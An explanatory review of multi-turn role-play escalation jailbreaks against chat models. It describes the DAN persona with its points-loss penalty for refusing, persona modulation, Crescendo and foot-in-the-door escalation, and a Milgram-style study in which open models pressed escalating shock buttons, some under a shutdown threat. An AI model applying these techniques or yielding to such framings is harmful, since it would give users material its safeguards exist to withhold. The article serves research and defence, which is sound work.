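# Multi-turn role-play escalation as a jailbreak pattern

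## Refusals, personas and conversation history

A jailbreak is an input, or a whole conversation, that gets a language model to produce something its training taught it to refuse. Multi-turn role-play escalation is a jailbreak of the conversational kind. The user gives the model a part to play, often moves it between several parts, and raises the severity of what the scene demands a little at a time. If the attempt works, the model ends up writing material that it would have refused had the user asked for it in the first message. (A turn, in this vocabulary, is one user message plus the model's reply.)

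The pattern depends on two facts about chat models. They refuse because training has made refusal likely, and they reread the entire conversation each time they reply.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) by training on an enormous amount of text, and chat training does not replace this. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, all models of this type "continue a sequence of tokens", with or without chat training.

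Refusals come from later training, for which developers have two main methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example requests paired with good replies, which for harmful requests are polite refusals. In preference training, people or a scoring model rate alternative replies, and the training shifts the model towards the higher-rated ones. The two methods produce similar results. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They class the Qwen and Yi models as aligned by fine-tuning and the Gemma and Llama models as aligned by preference optimisation, and both groups refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions.

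*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's refusal training. The company's models traditionally learned a "refusal boundary", meaning that they inferred the user's intent from the prompt and then either complied in full or declined in full. For o1 and o3, which are reasoning models that write out their working before they answer, developers attached the written safety policy to a prompt and had a model consult it and answer. They then deleted the policy from the training example but kept the reasoning and the answer. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies and penalises bad ones, came afterwards. A model trained this way may well reason about the policy before it replies, but it relies on what it learned in training rather than on a copy of the policy in the prompt.

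Whether a model refuses depends partly on how the user phrases the request. Yuan and colleagues show two prompts that seek exactly the same hazardous technical details. The model o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded like it came from someone who wanted to act on them. Most people picture refusal as software checking a list of forbidden subjects, but such a check would give both prompts the same verdict. Some products also run separate filters around the model, which are a different mechanism.

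In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, varying only the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests drew different decisions (refusal, partial answer or compliance) on different runs. Some of that is noise in the scoring, and the models are small (7 to 12 billion parameters), so the percentages may not hold for the largest current systems. The differences between subjects are more informative than the total. Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs agreed, and found that 89.3% of the copyright requests were unstable and none of the 15 self-harm requests were. He argues that models refuse less consistently where the boundary of harm is vague. Role-play may work partly by making it less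 clear whether a request is harmful, though Larsen did not test this.

OpenAI has since changed its training objective, and for GPT-5 it used a method that Yuan and colleagues call safe-completions. The reward for a reply is $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ scores helpfulness and $s$ scores compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A reply that badly violates the policy gets no reward, however helpful it is. This training puts more weight on what the reply contains and less on what the user seems to intend. In a controlled comparison, it made models safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on openly malicious ones. If a fictional scene works by disguising intent, such training should make it less effective. But the comparison used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, which is a different test from having a user build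 a scene over twenty messages, and the resulting behavior is still a learned tendency.

### How a conversation reaches the model

A chat model keeps nothing between replies, although a chat window can make it seem to remember. Anthropic describes its developer interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the full conversation with every request, and OpenAI calls each request "independent and stateless". Anthropic has a beta option that stores the conversation on its servers so that the program doesn't have to resend it, but the earlier turns are still part of the model's input. Software joins the turns into one text, with markers showing who wrote each, and the model continues that text from where the assistant's next reply should begin.

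Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 45 multi-turn jailbreak methods, write the process like this:

$$r_t \sim V(\cdot \mid q_t, H_{t-1}), \qquad H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(q_t, r_t)\}$$

Here $q_t$ is the user's message on turn $t$, $H_{t-1}$ is the dialogue history up to that point, and $V$ is the model, which draws the reply $r_t$ from a range of possible replies. The history matters more for role-play, because each reply joins it and becomes input to every later one. The model's only record of what it said earlier is the text labelled as its own in that history. Anthropic's documentation notes that earlier assistant turns need not have come from its model Claude, since a developer can write them in.

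Suppose the assistant has spoken as a harsh prison officer for six turns. For a system that predicts how text continues, those turns are evidence of what kind of text this is, and a seventh turn in character fits that evidence much better than a sudden refusal. By the same logic, an early refusal should make later refusals more likely.

Two studies have tested whether models rely on earlier replies in this way, both on everyday tasks. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used recorded conversations to compare replies that four models wrote from the full history with replies they wrote from a trimmed one. One-sentence summaries of the assistant's earlier turns often worked as well as the full text, or better. Models given the full text tended to rehash it. In one case, the user asked for code that used a different method, and the model introduced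 a bug by carrying over a setting from the old code. Huang and colleagues call this "context pollution". In their main experiment, the earlier replies came from the recorded chats, so a model could pick up errors from text that another model had written under the assistant's label.

The other study isolates the cause better. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed finished conversations with the same user messages but replaced each earlier assistant reply with a bare acknowledgement. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shorter history might explain even this small gain, so they also tested filler as long as the original replies on a subset of 264 conversations. The gain was 0.068 with the long filler and 0.069 with the short, so the content of the replies is a likelier cause than their length.

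They then changed one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. Most single changes did not affect the final result, but in 63.7% of the conversations at least one change improved it. A few replies therefore seem to have most of the influence on the result. None of these tasks involved a harmful request, so the two studies support the mechanism but don't show that it gradually weakens refusals.

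### Roles, alternation and escalation

The jailbreak pattern combines three ingredients, each of which can also occur alone.

An assigned role, or persona, is a character that the user asks the model to speak as instead of its default assistant persona, which comes from training. The three most important roles here are the authority, who gives orders; the follower, who obeys them; and the punisher, who penalizes anyone who doesn't. The model may play any of these while the user plays another or directs the scene from outside.

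The penalty may fall on a fictional character, such as a prisoner or a recruit, which makes cruelty part of the content the model writes. It may instead fall on the model itself, when the user announces that the model will lose something within the game if it refuses. Only the second kind penalizes refusal. An experiment that includes one kind has not tested the other, even if both involve "punishment".

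Alternation means that the model switches roles during the conversation, giving orders in one turn and obeying in another. This could matter because, once the model has played the authority, the order that the follower must obey is already in the transcript under the assistant's own label. A natural test of this hypothesis would compare alternation with a fixed role held for the same number of turns.

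In escalation, the user makes each request slightly more severe than the last. A later request can therefore look modest compared with the message just before it, even if it would look extreme compared with an ordinary opening message. In their survey, Li and colleagues call the wider family dialogue-escalation attacks and describe earlier turns as making a later prohibited request appear coherent and justified.

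Their survey sorts multi-turn methods into four overlapping families: attacks that escalate within a dialogue, revise their strategy, explore several branches of a conversation, or split a goal across separate sessions. None of the four is defined by alternation between roles, and the combination of all three ingredients appears to have no standard name. "Authority", "follower" and "punisher" are also plain descriptions rather than terms of art, so searching the technical literature for them will probably turn up little.

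The effects of step arrangement, dialogue length and roles are hard to separate because the three tend to occur together. According to the survey, methods that arrange their steps more carefully also produce longer dialogues, so a higher success rate could come from either the arrangement or the length. Switching roles within a scene also takes more turns, which leaves more room to escalate. An experiment can isolate the effect of one factor only if it holds the others constant.

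### Measuring success and refusal

Most of the evidence comes as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests on which a model complies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rate depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed per request. In a published comparison that the paper examines, one method scored 0.89 with 392 attempts at each request, needing only one success, while a rival scored 0.31 with a single scored attempt. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts with probability $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 0.98.

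A longer conversation gives an attack more chances to succeed, because the survey counts it as successful if any turn within the limit produces a reply that scores above the threshold. If each of ten turns had an independent 5% chance, the attack would succeed about 40% of the time with no escalation at all. Real turns are not independent, since escalation relies on earlier turns affecting later ones, but the example shows why a long role-play needs a control of equal length. The test requests can also mislead. In one widely used set, Chouldechova and colleagues found that only 1 of 10 "harmful" prompts about political activities clearly broke the policy it was supposed to break.

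Researchers also have to decide which replies count as compliance. The simplest method searches for stock apologies, but it misses replies that apologise and then help. Researchers therefore mostly use a judge model, a language model that scores whether a reply is harmful. Judges also make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the model's true rate of harmful replies, TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models have the same true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46.

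The accuracy of judges in practice is less settled. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judge models with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges often performed near chance under attack conditions, and that their errors inflated the reported success of many attacks. The human labellers saw only replies that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the easy refusals, so the near-chance result may not hold for all replies. Judges also often miss harmful replies. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of a reply could raise the share of harmful replies that a judge missed by as much as 0.24.

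Fiction makes the judge's task harder still. A villain's threats may be harmless in a story, but usable instructions are still usable when a villain recites them. A judge has to read the context to tell these apart, and *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found that the 13 judges it tested were unlikely to change a verdict when the context departed from what the judge already treated as unsafe. A success rate for role-play could therefore be too high or too low, perhaps depending on the scene.

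A last measure looks inside the model. As a model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, its activations. Arditi and colleagues averaged these over 128 harmful instructions and again over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They did this at many points in each model and kept the difference that best controlled refusal, called the refusal direction. When they removed it from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusals. Researchers can also measure activations along this direction at each turn of a conversation.

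A direction taken from one kind of refusal may miss another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds and found distinct directions, with refusals on safety grounds closer to one another than to refusals that arise because the model lacks an ability or the question is unclear. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites Zhao and colleagues (2025), who separate a direction for refusal from a direction for harmfulness. On their account, a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model's activations still represent the request as harmful, so a falling reading on the refusal direction does not show that the model has stopped detecting the harm.

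## Persona prompts and gradual escalation, 2022 to 2025

Role-play and escalation began as separate kinds of jailbreak. Ordinary ChatGPT users came up with role-play jailbreaks within weeks of the product's release in November 2022, usually as a single message. Researchers began publishing on gradual escalation in early 2024. Newer models have since replaced nearly all the models in these studies, so the success rates below are historical results, not estimates for current systems.

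### "Do Anything Now"

The best-known persona prompt asked ChatGPT to speak as DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character supposedly free of ChatGPT's rules. Reddit users shared it and kept rewriting it, reaching version 5.0 by early February 2023.

That version added a penalty, which turned the punisher role on the model itself. According to Security Today's *See How Reddit Users Have Unlocked the Dark Side of ChatGPT* (2023), which relays a CNBC report, the character started with 35 tokens and lost four each time it rejected a request. (These tokens were points in a game, not the tokens of text that a model predicts.) The ninth refusal would have used them up, and the character would have "died".

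The score existed only as words in the conversation, and nothing enforced the penalty. But in a story where a character dies for refusing, an answer may be a more likely next line than a refusal. That would explain the threat's effect without assuming that the model feared anything.

It is unclear whether the points penalty worked. Futurism's *DAN vs ChatGPT* quotes the penalty's inventor, a user called SessionGloomy, who thought it had "a kind of effect of scaring DAN into submission". Testing this would require running the same persona many times with and without the points, and the press reports describe no such test. SessionGloomy also admitted that ChatGPT went back to refusing when a request was too obvious, so the persona was unreliable even when it was new.

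The claimed results were also milder than the name suggests. According to Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*, the creator said the prompt could produce violent stories, outrageous statements endorsing discrimination, and confident predictions about the future. These broke ChatGPT's rules, but later studies mostly test for a different kind of harm, usable instructions.

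### Personas in research

Persona modulation automated the users' technique. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues (2023) had one language model write the persona prompts for attacking another. GPT-4's rate of harmful replies rose from 0.23% to 42.5%, and the same prompts produced harmful replies at rates of 61.0% on Claude 2 and 35.9% on Vicuna, an open model. The method's main contribution was scale, since Reddit users had written each persona by hand.

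*DeepInception* (2023) drew on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments and placed requests inside layers of fiction. It tested open and closed models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and reported success rates competitive with earlier jailbreaks. It also reported that models continued to comply in later turns, an early sign that a fictional frame can keep working after the message that sets it up. The link to Milgram is fairly loose, because his experiments did not use nested fiction. The method's success is therefore weak evidence about whether an authority figure makes a model more obedient.

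In *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues (2023) moved the persona into a multi-turn conversation. Unlike DAN, which openly told the model to ignore its constraints, their prompts used detailed fictional characters, such as a spy or a hacker, for whom a harmful answer is just part of the role. They argue that this hides the user's intent better and makes the attack harder to detect.

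The paper first appeared in 2023, and a later version added models released up to 2025. In that version, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answered 40 of 40 illicit questions, GPT-4o-mini answered 39, and GPT-3.5-turbo answered 38. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each answered two of two. The abstract lists all six models together, but the evidence for the last two is much weaker. A model that complied with only 22% of such questions would answer two of two about one time in 20, but it would have to comply with about 93% to answer 40 of 40 that often.

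In this study, an attack succeeds if the model gives dangerous information, even if it adds an ethical warning or tries to discourage the user. That seems right for instructions, which work just as well with a warning attached. In the automated runs, the judge was GPT-4o-mini, also one of the models under attack.

In informal early trials, Collu and colleagues could not get past the safeguards with notorious real people such as Hitler or Pablo Escobar, because the models easily flagged those prompts as unethical. The models also answered more readily about industrial espionage than about hatred of minorities, and the researchers suspect that words naming a group of people set off refusals. These results suggest that a persona helps the attacker most when neither the character nor the subject is an obvious warning sign. Larsen's finding that refusals are steadier for some subjects than for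 others is consistent with this.

Collu and colleagues explain why the attack works by assuming that a model is a mixture of many characters learned from its training text, and that later training has made a truthful assistant dominant. On this view, a detailed enough villain displaces the assistant. Their success counts fit this explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one, that the story just disguises the request.

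### Staying in character or refusing

A model playing a character should sound like that character and still refuse what it was trained to refuse. These requirements rarely conflict when the character is a kindly schoolteacher. But a poisoner in a crime story would probably answer a question about poison, so the model has to break either character or its safety rules, unless it can find a refusal that the poisoner could plausibly give.

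Liao, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Stay in Character, Stay Safe*, build a defence around that third option. They score each reply as

$$J = S \cdot C$$

where $S$ measures safety and $C$ measures consistency with the character. Because the score is a product, like OpenAI's safe-completions reward, a safe reply in the wrong voice scores badly, and so does a perfect imitation that gives away something dangerous.

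In the paper's worked example, a user asks two characters, the musketeer D'Artagnan and the horror-film killer Freddy Krueger, for an undetectable poison. The undefended model refuses both times but breaks character, answering in the flat tone of a safety notice. This is the opposite of a jailbreak, in which the model stays in character and complies. With the defence, D'Artagnan calls poison a coward's weapon and Krueger mocks the user for wanting something so dull. Krueger also recommends claws instead, and the paper marks his reply as safe. That verdict is defensible because the reply contains no recipe, but it shows how much a safety score for fiction depends on what the scorer decides to count.

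*Beware of Your Po!* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has the best measurement of how much the conflict weakens refusals. The researchers trained 95 copies of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, each to play a different character. On a standard set of 520 harmful requests, the average refusal rate fell from 98.46% to 74.78%. It fell further for more villainous characters.

This was fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, unlike typing a persona into a chat window. Zhao and colleagues note earlier findings that even harmless fine-tuning data can reduce safety, so some of the drop may come from the extra training rather than the characters. The pattern among villains is harder to explain that way. They also tested prompts without fine-tuning, by putting instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation. A character profile improved the role-play,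 and further unsafe guidelines cut refusals from 91.4% to 63.3% on another set of requests. But the comparison gives no refusal rate for the profile by itself, so it doesn't show how much a persona prompt alone affects refusals.

The effect also varied by model. Training on ten characters lowered the average refusal rate across three sets of harmful requests by 22 percentage points for LLaMA-3, 13 for Qwen2.5 and 7 for Gemma-2. Under five existing jailbreak attacks, LLaMA-3's refusals fell from 78.8% to 46.1%, while the other two models' refusals rose slightly.

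Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, add that the risk of a villain role becomes pronounced only when the user's question closely matches the character's background, such as when a user asks the Joker about bombs. They call this "risk coupling". In a controlled experiment, they raised the share of villain dialogue in a model's training data from 0 to 50%. Its scores for role knowledge and style improved steadily, but its scores on offensiveness and bias got worse. The safety scores come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't directly measure whether the model would write bomb instructions as the Joker.

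Should we conclude that better acting always costs safety? Probably not. Zhao and colleagues recovered much of the loss by treating some training examples differently from others. For each example, they measured how far a character profile raised the probability of the reply above its level in the original model, and how far the profile and a set of unsafe guidelines raised it together. The original model's probability is the same in both measurements and cancels out, so the method picks out the examples where

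$$P_{\text{unsafe}}(y \mid x) > P_{\text{role}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the reply, $P_{\text{role}}$ is the reply's probability when the model is given the character profile, and $P_{\text{unsafe}}$ is its probability when the model is also given the unsafe guidelines. A model trained on such a reply probably learns more about being harmful than about playing the character, so on those examples the training keeps the model close to its original behavior. LLaMA-3 trained this way refused 87.1% of harmful requests, compared with 73.0% after ordinary role-play training and 95.1% before any role-play training. Its role-play score was no lower than with ordinary role-play training.

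Liao and colleagues got a similar result without retraining, by giving the model written rules and example replies for each character. GPT-5.2's role-play score rose from 23.4 to 35.6, and its refusal rate on plainly harmful requests rose slightly, from 97.2% to 97.8%. Their main jailbreak results are for requests hidden in ciphers or computer code, not for persona attacks.

A separate test in the same paper, closer to multi-turn escalation, used an automated attacker that wrote requests aimed at a character's particular traits and revised its approach after each failure. The undefended model refused 71% of the attacker's requests after 250 rounds of revision and 62% after 1,000. Refusals fell steadily between those points, but each rate is based on only 100 requests, so the nine-point drop could easily be chance. Against the strongest attacker, the fully developed defence raised refusals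 from 62% to 76%.

### Crescendo and foot-in-the-door

In *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described Crescendo, an escalation attack that does not require the model to play a character. The conversation starts harmlessly and moves towards the forbidden request by building on the model's own replies. They tested it on chat models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. On a subset of a standard set of harmful requests, their automated version outperformed other jailbreak methods by 29 to 61% on GPT-4 and by 49 to 71% on Gemini Pro.

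Foot-in-the-door attacks are named after an effect in social psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small favour are more likely to agree to a bigger one. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used the idea to explain jailbreaks and reported an average success rate of 83.9% on eight models. Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025) automated a multi-turn version and reported a success rate of 94% on seven models.

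A long conversation also gives an attacker more chances, so the 2026 survey by Li and colleagues tested whether gradual escalation itself matters. They put 100 harmful requests to four models in three ways: once, plainly; up to ten times, rephrased after each refusal; and at the end of a foot-in-the-door conversation of up to ten turns. GPT-4o complied with 12% of the plain requests, 18% of the repeated ones and 71% of the escalated ones. The figures for Llama-3.3-70B were 5%, 9% and 44%, and the other two models showed the same pattern at higher rates.

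Repeating the request achieved very little. But repetition is a biased control for conversation length, because it fills the history with refusals, which should make further refusals more likely. Ten turns of friendly, harmless conversation before the request would be a fairer control.

The survey's second experiment comes closer to that. It used an older method in which a series of preparatory questions, each labelled by severity, precedes the final harmful request. Li and colleagues kept the number of turns fixed and compared three versions. The severity rose step by step in the first, stayed mild throughout in the second, and followed a random order in the third. The table gives the share of 50 final requests on which each model complied.

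| Model | Rising severity | Mild throughout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Rising severity did best on four of the seven models and tied for best with one of the alternatives on the other three, though Li and colleagues write that it did best on all of them. On Qwen2 it led by two or three requests out of 50, and on Gemma-2 it beat random order by three. It had a large advantage over both alternatives only on Llama-3, with 41 successes against 23 and 24.

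Another experiment on the same models gives a further reason to be careful with the smaller gaps. Li and colleagues compared ways of spacing the steps. Even spacing, which is close to the rising order in the table, ended at 96% on ChatGLM and 68% on Llama-3, compared with 74% and 82% in the first experiment. Differences between the two set-ups may explain this, but if they don't, a gap of ten or even 20 points between two orders could be noise. Even spacing had the highest average across the seven models, at 90%, though other spacings did better on some models.

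### Why a gradual rise might work

A common explanation for why gradual escalation works is that the model evaluates each request mainly against the previous one, so a small step looks acceptable. Another is that the model continues from its own earlier replies.

The two explanations predict different results when the preparatory questions stay mild and the final request is a big jump from the message before it. If the size of the step matters, the model should refuse. The second explanation predicts that the attack should often work anyway, because the history is still full of cooperative replies. On the two Vicuna models, the attack worked exactly as often as gradual escalation, but on Llama-3 it worked little more than half as often. Both mechanisms may operate, and their relative weight seems to depend on the model.

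The random-order result also fits the second explanation quite well. A severe question near the start may draw a refusal, which then stays in the conversation history. This could be why the Vicuna models complied so rarely in that condition, though the success rates alone don't show where any refusals occurred.

Li and colleagues also mention recency bias (giving too much weight to the latest text) and instruction drift, in which the model follows its original instructions less closely as the conversation grows. They conclude only that the results are "consistent with" a contribution from how the turns are organised, beyond the amount of text, which is about as much as the evidence supports. The comparison with human psychology is only an analogy. People may agree to the larger favour because they have come to see themselves as helpful, but a language model can produce the same pattern just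 by predicting consistent text.

### Where role-play fits among multi-turn attacks

About 40 of the 45 methods in the survey carry the dialogue-escalation label. The label covers gradual escalation, methods that use earlier turns to shift the model's attention, and methods that divide a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. Crescendo is also labeled strategy refinement, because the attacker revises the plan in response to what the model says. The foot-in-the-door method of Weng and colleagues has only the dialogue-escalation label.

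Li and colleagues used one attack framework with a fixed number of turns to compare a plan written in advance with an attacker model that revises its approach after each reply. Revising raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 54% to 82%. A human user directing a scene can adapt in the same way, so tests that use a fixed script may underestimate what a determined person could do with role-play.

The survey has no category for role-play. It separately records features such as images, tools and human participation, but not whether the model is playing a character. It includes only attacks that use at least two messages with replies, or several coordinated conversations. This excludes persona prompts that work in one message, as DAN typically did. *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* uses several turns but isn't among the survey's 45 methods.

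The survey classifies attacks by how the attacker arranges harmful intent over time, so a persona, which is part of a turn's content, can appear in any of its families. A role-play whose demands rise gradually would presumably count as dialogue escalation, as would a conversation with the same rise and no characters. The classification therefore doesn't show whether the characters add anything. Most persona studies have the opposite gap because they test a character without varying how quickly the demands rise.

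### What developers changed

Developers responded to both families, in training and in the software around the model. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model to prioritize a developer's instructions over conflicting ones from a user. This applies directly to prompts like DAN, in which a user claims to replace the rules. OpenAI's later training methods should, in principle, also make fiction less useful as an excuse.

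Filters that checked only one message at a time were an obvious weak point against gradual escalation. Microsoft, where the Crescendo researchers worked, announced in April 2024 that it had adapted its input filter to evaluate the pattern of the earlier conversation as well as the latest message. Collu and colleagues disclosed their persona attack to OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

Developers change several things between releases, so it is difficult to say how much any one change achieved. There are some signs of progress. Collu and colleagues tried to reproduce an earlier attack whose description closely matches persona modulation, and failed because the model consistently flagged the prompts as policy violations. Their own, less direct personas still worked on GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model. In the survey's foot-in-the-door test, success fell from 96% on Llama-3 to 44% on the later Llama-3.3-70B,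 but the two models may differ in both size and safety training.

Personas also still work. *Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) used an automated search to evolve adversarial characters and found that they raised success rates on several sets of harmful requests not used in the search. A character that works on many unfamiliar requests exposes a more general weakness than a disguise written for one request. The paper proposes training models so that their decision to refuse stays the same whichever character they are playing.

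## An obedience experiment with language models in the punishing role

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, published in 1963, combined an assigned role, an insistent authority and harm that rose in small steps. Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, gave the punishing role to language models. The model kept that role throughout, so their experiment is relevant to assigned roles and escalation but not to alternation between roles.

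### Milgram's study

Milgram told volunteers at Yale that they were taking part in research on memory. A rigged draw made every volunteer the "teacher". The "learner" was a confederate, whom Robbins describes in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* as a mild-mannered accountant of 47. The teacher watched the experimenter strap the learner into a chair in the next room, then sat down at a fake shock generator with 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Each time the learner answered wrongly, the teacher had to use the next switch up. The learner protested and eventually fell silent. Whenever the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him in set phrases to continue.

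Before the study, 14 psychology students at Yale predicted, on average, that 1.2% of volunteers would go to 450 volts, and the most pessimistic student predicted 3%, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). Of the 40 volunteers, 26 (65%) did. Every volunteer faced both the insistence and the small steps, so the result doesn't show how much either contributed.

According to Pihlakas and Dagohoy, a recent re-analysis by Kaposi and Sumeghy (2026) found that participants classed as fully obedient broke the rules of the memory test in nearly half of the shock sequences they gave. For example, some teachers read out the next question over the learner's protests. Pihlakas and Dagohoy mention this as a sign that the 65% may understate how willing people were. It could also mean that the teachers were hurrying to finish.

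### The version for language models

In the 2026 experiment, software played the experimenter and the learner with prewritten lines, and the model under test played the teacher, who had 12 shock buttons. The learner barely noticed the first shocks, reported severe pain at buttons 7 and 8, asked to stop at 9 and 10, and no longer responded after 11.

The model had to start each reply with a fixed word for "pressed" or "refused", and could then add a comment. Each time it refused, the experimenter insisted more firmly. He could insist five times in the whole run, and the next refusal ended the run. A model could therefore refuse to press one button, give in, and still go on to press the last one.

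Pihlakas and Dagohoy tested 11 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with content filtering turned off. They varied three things:

- **Comments.** The model's comments either stayed in the dialogue history or disappeared from it, leaving only the action words. Software that runs models as agents often trims histories like this to save space.
- **Forced presses.** In half the conditions, the software pressed every odd-numbered button itself and recorded the press under the assistant's label, without consulting the model.
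- **Shutdown threat.** The fifth insistence was either Milgram's line that the teacher has no choice or a threat to shut the model down.

The three settings give eight conditions, each run 30 times per model, for a total of 2,640 runs. The condition closest to Milgram's experiment kept the comments and had neither threats nor forced presses.

### How many went to the end

According to the paper's abstract, "most models reached or approached the final shock level" before refusing. Some of the paper's tables support this claim, but others do not.

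One table gives the highest button that each model pressed in any of the 30 runs of a condition. Every model except Kimi-K2.5 reached button 12, the last one, in at least one condition, which makes 10 of the 11. But a single unusual run can determine the maximum, and a model with only a 1% chance of reaching button 12 in each run would probably do so at least once in 240 runs.

The counts of final shocks look quite different. In the table below, the first two columns of numbers come from conditions without threats or forced presses. The last column gives the average of the highest button pressed in each run, across all eight conditions.

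| Model | Final shocks, comments kept (of 30) | Final shocks, comments removed (of 30) | Final shocks, all conditions (of 240) | Average highest button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 28 | 29 | 230 | 11.9 |
| Gemma-3n | 15 | 30 | 202 | 11.4 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 | 20 | 183 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 18 | 74 | 9.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 7 | 61 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 11 | 5.3 |
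| Mistral-Small-24B | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |

The models gave the final shock in 800 of the 2,640 runs (30%), and three models account for 615 of those 800. The other eight gave it in fewer than 10% of their runs. MiniMax-M2.5 counts as having "reached" the last level, but it did so in only one of its 240 runs and on average stopped at the first or second button.

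In the condition closest to Milgram's, the total was 65 final shocks in 330 runs, or 20%, and six of the 11 models gave none. This is well below the 65% of Milgram's volunteers, though the comparison is loose. Thirty runs of one model are not thirty people, and a different choice of models would have given a different average. The number of steps differs too. (Pihlakas and Dagohoy write that Milgram used 20 buttons, but he used 30.)

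"Approached" is harder to judge because the paper gives no threshold for it. Six of the 11 models, a bare majority, averaged button 8 or higher, and five averaged button 9 or higher, where button 9 is the point at which the learner first asks to stop. I would state the finding more modestly if LFM2 and Gemma had not gone to the end in 90% of their runs.

Small size alone doesn't explain the pattern. The three most compliant models are fairly small, but so are Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small, which rarely gave the final shock.

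### What the three settings changed

Removing the comments from the history had the clearest effect, most visibly in DeepSeek-V3. Without threats or forced presses, DeepSeek-V3 gave the final shock in none of 30 runs when its comments were kept and in 18 of 30 when they were removed. Pihlakas and Dagohoy ran no significance tests, but a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a million tries. Across all models and conditions, final shocks rose from 330 to 470 out of 1,320. DeepSeek and Gemma account for two-thirds of the increase.

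One explanation is that a comment voicing concern stays in the history and makes a later refusal more consistent with what came before. DeepSeek first refused at button 7.9 on average with comments and 10.3 without, so the comments seem to have mattered even before the history contained a refusal. Another explanation is that removing the comments leaves a column of identical action words, which is an easier pattern to continue. Replacing the comments with neutral filler of the same length would help separate the two explanations. It would also help to know how often the comments contained any hesitation. Pihlakas and Dagohoy report that models expressed distress while complying, but they haven't counted how often.

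The trimming here kept the presses but deleted the reasons for them. That may explain why this result seems to differ from that of Huang and colleagues, who found that models often do as well or better on everyday tasks when their earlier replies are trimmed. Pihlakas and Dagohoy sensibly recommend that agent software keep the comments in which a model gives its reasons.

Forced presses raised the number of final shocks from 341 to 459 out of 1,320, but this comparison is flawed because a model that decides only on the even-numbered buttons has six chances to refuse instead of twelve. If it pressed with probability 0.9 at every decision, it would reach the end 28% of the time with twelve decisions and 53% with six, even if the forced presses had no influence on it.

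The results for Kimi-K2.5 are slightly better evidence that forced presses have an influence. With comments kept and no threat, its first refusal came at button 6.1 on average without forced presses and at 8.6 with them. If the software made every second decision, a model with a fixed limit would pass that limit by at most one button. But refusals that depend partly on chance could be delayed further, so the experiment needs a condition that skips the same decisions without adding a press to the history.

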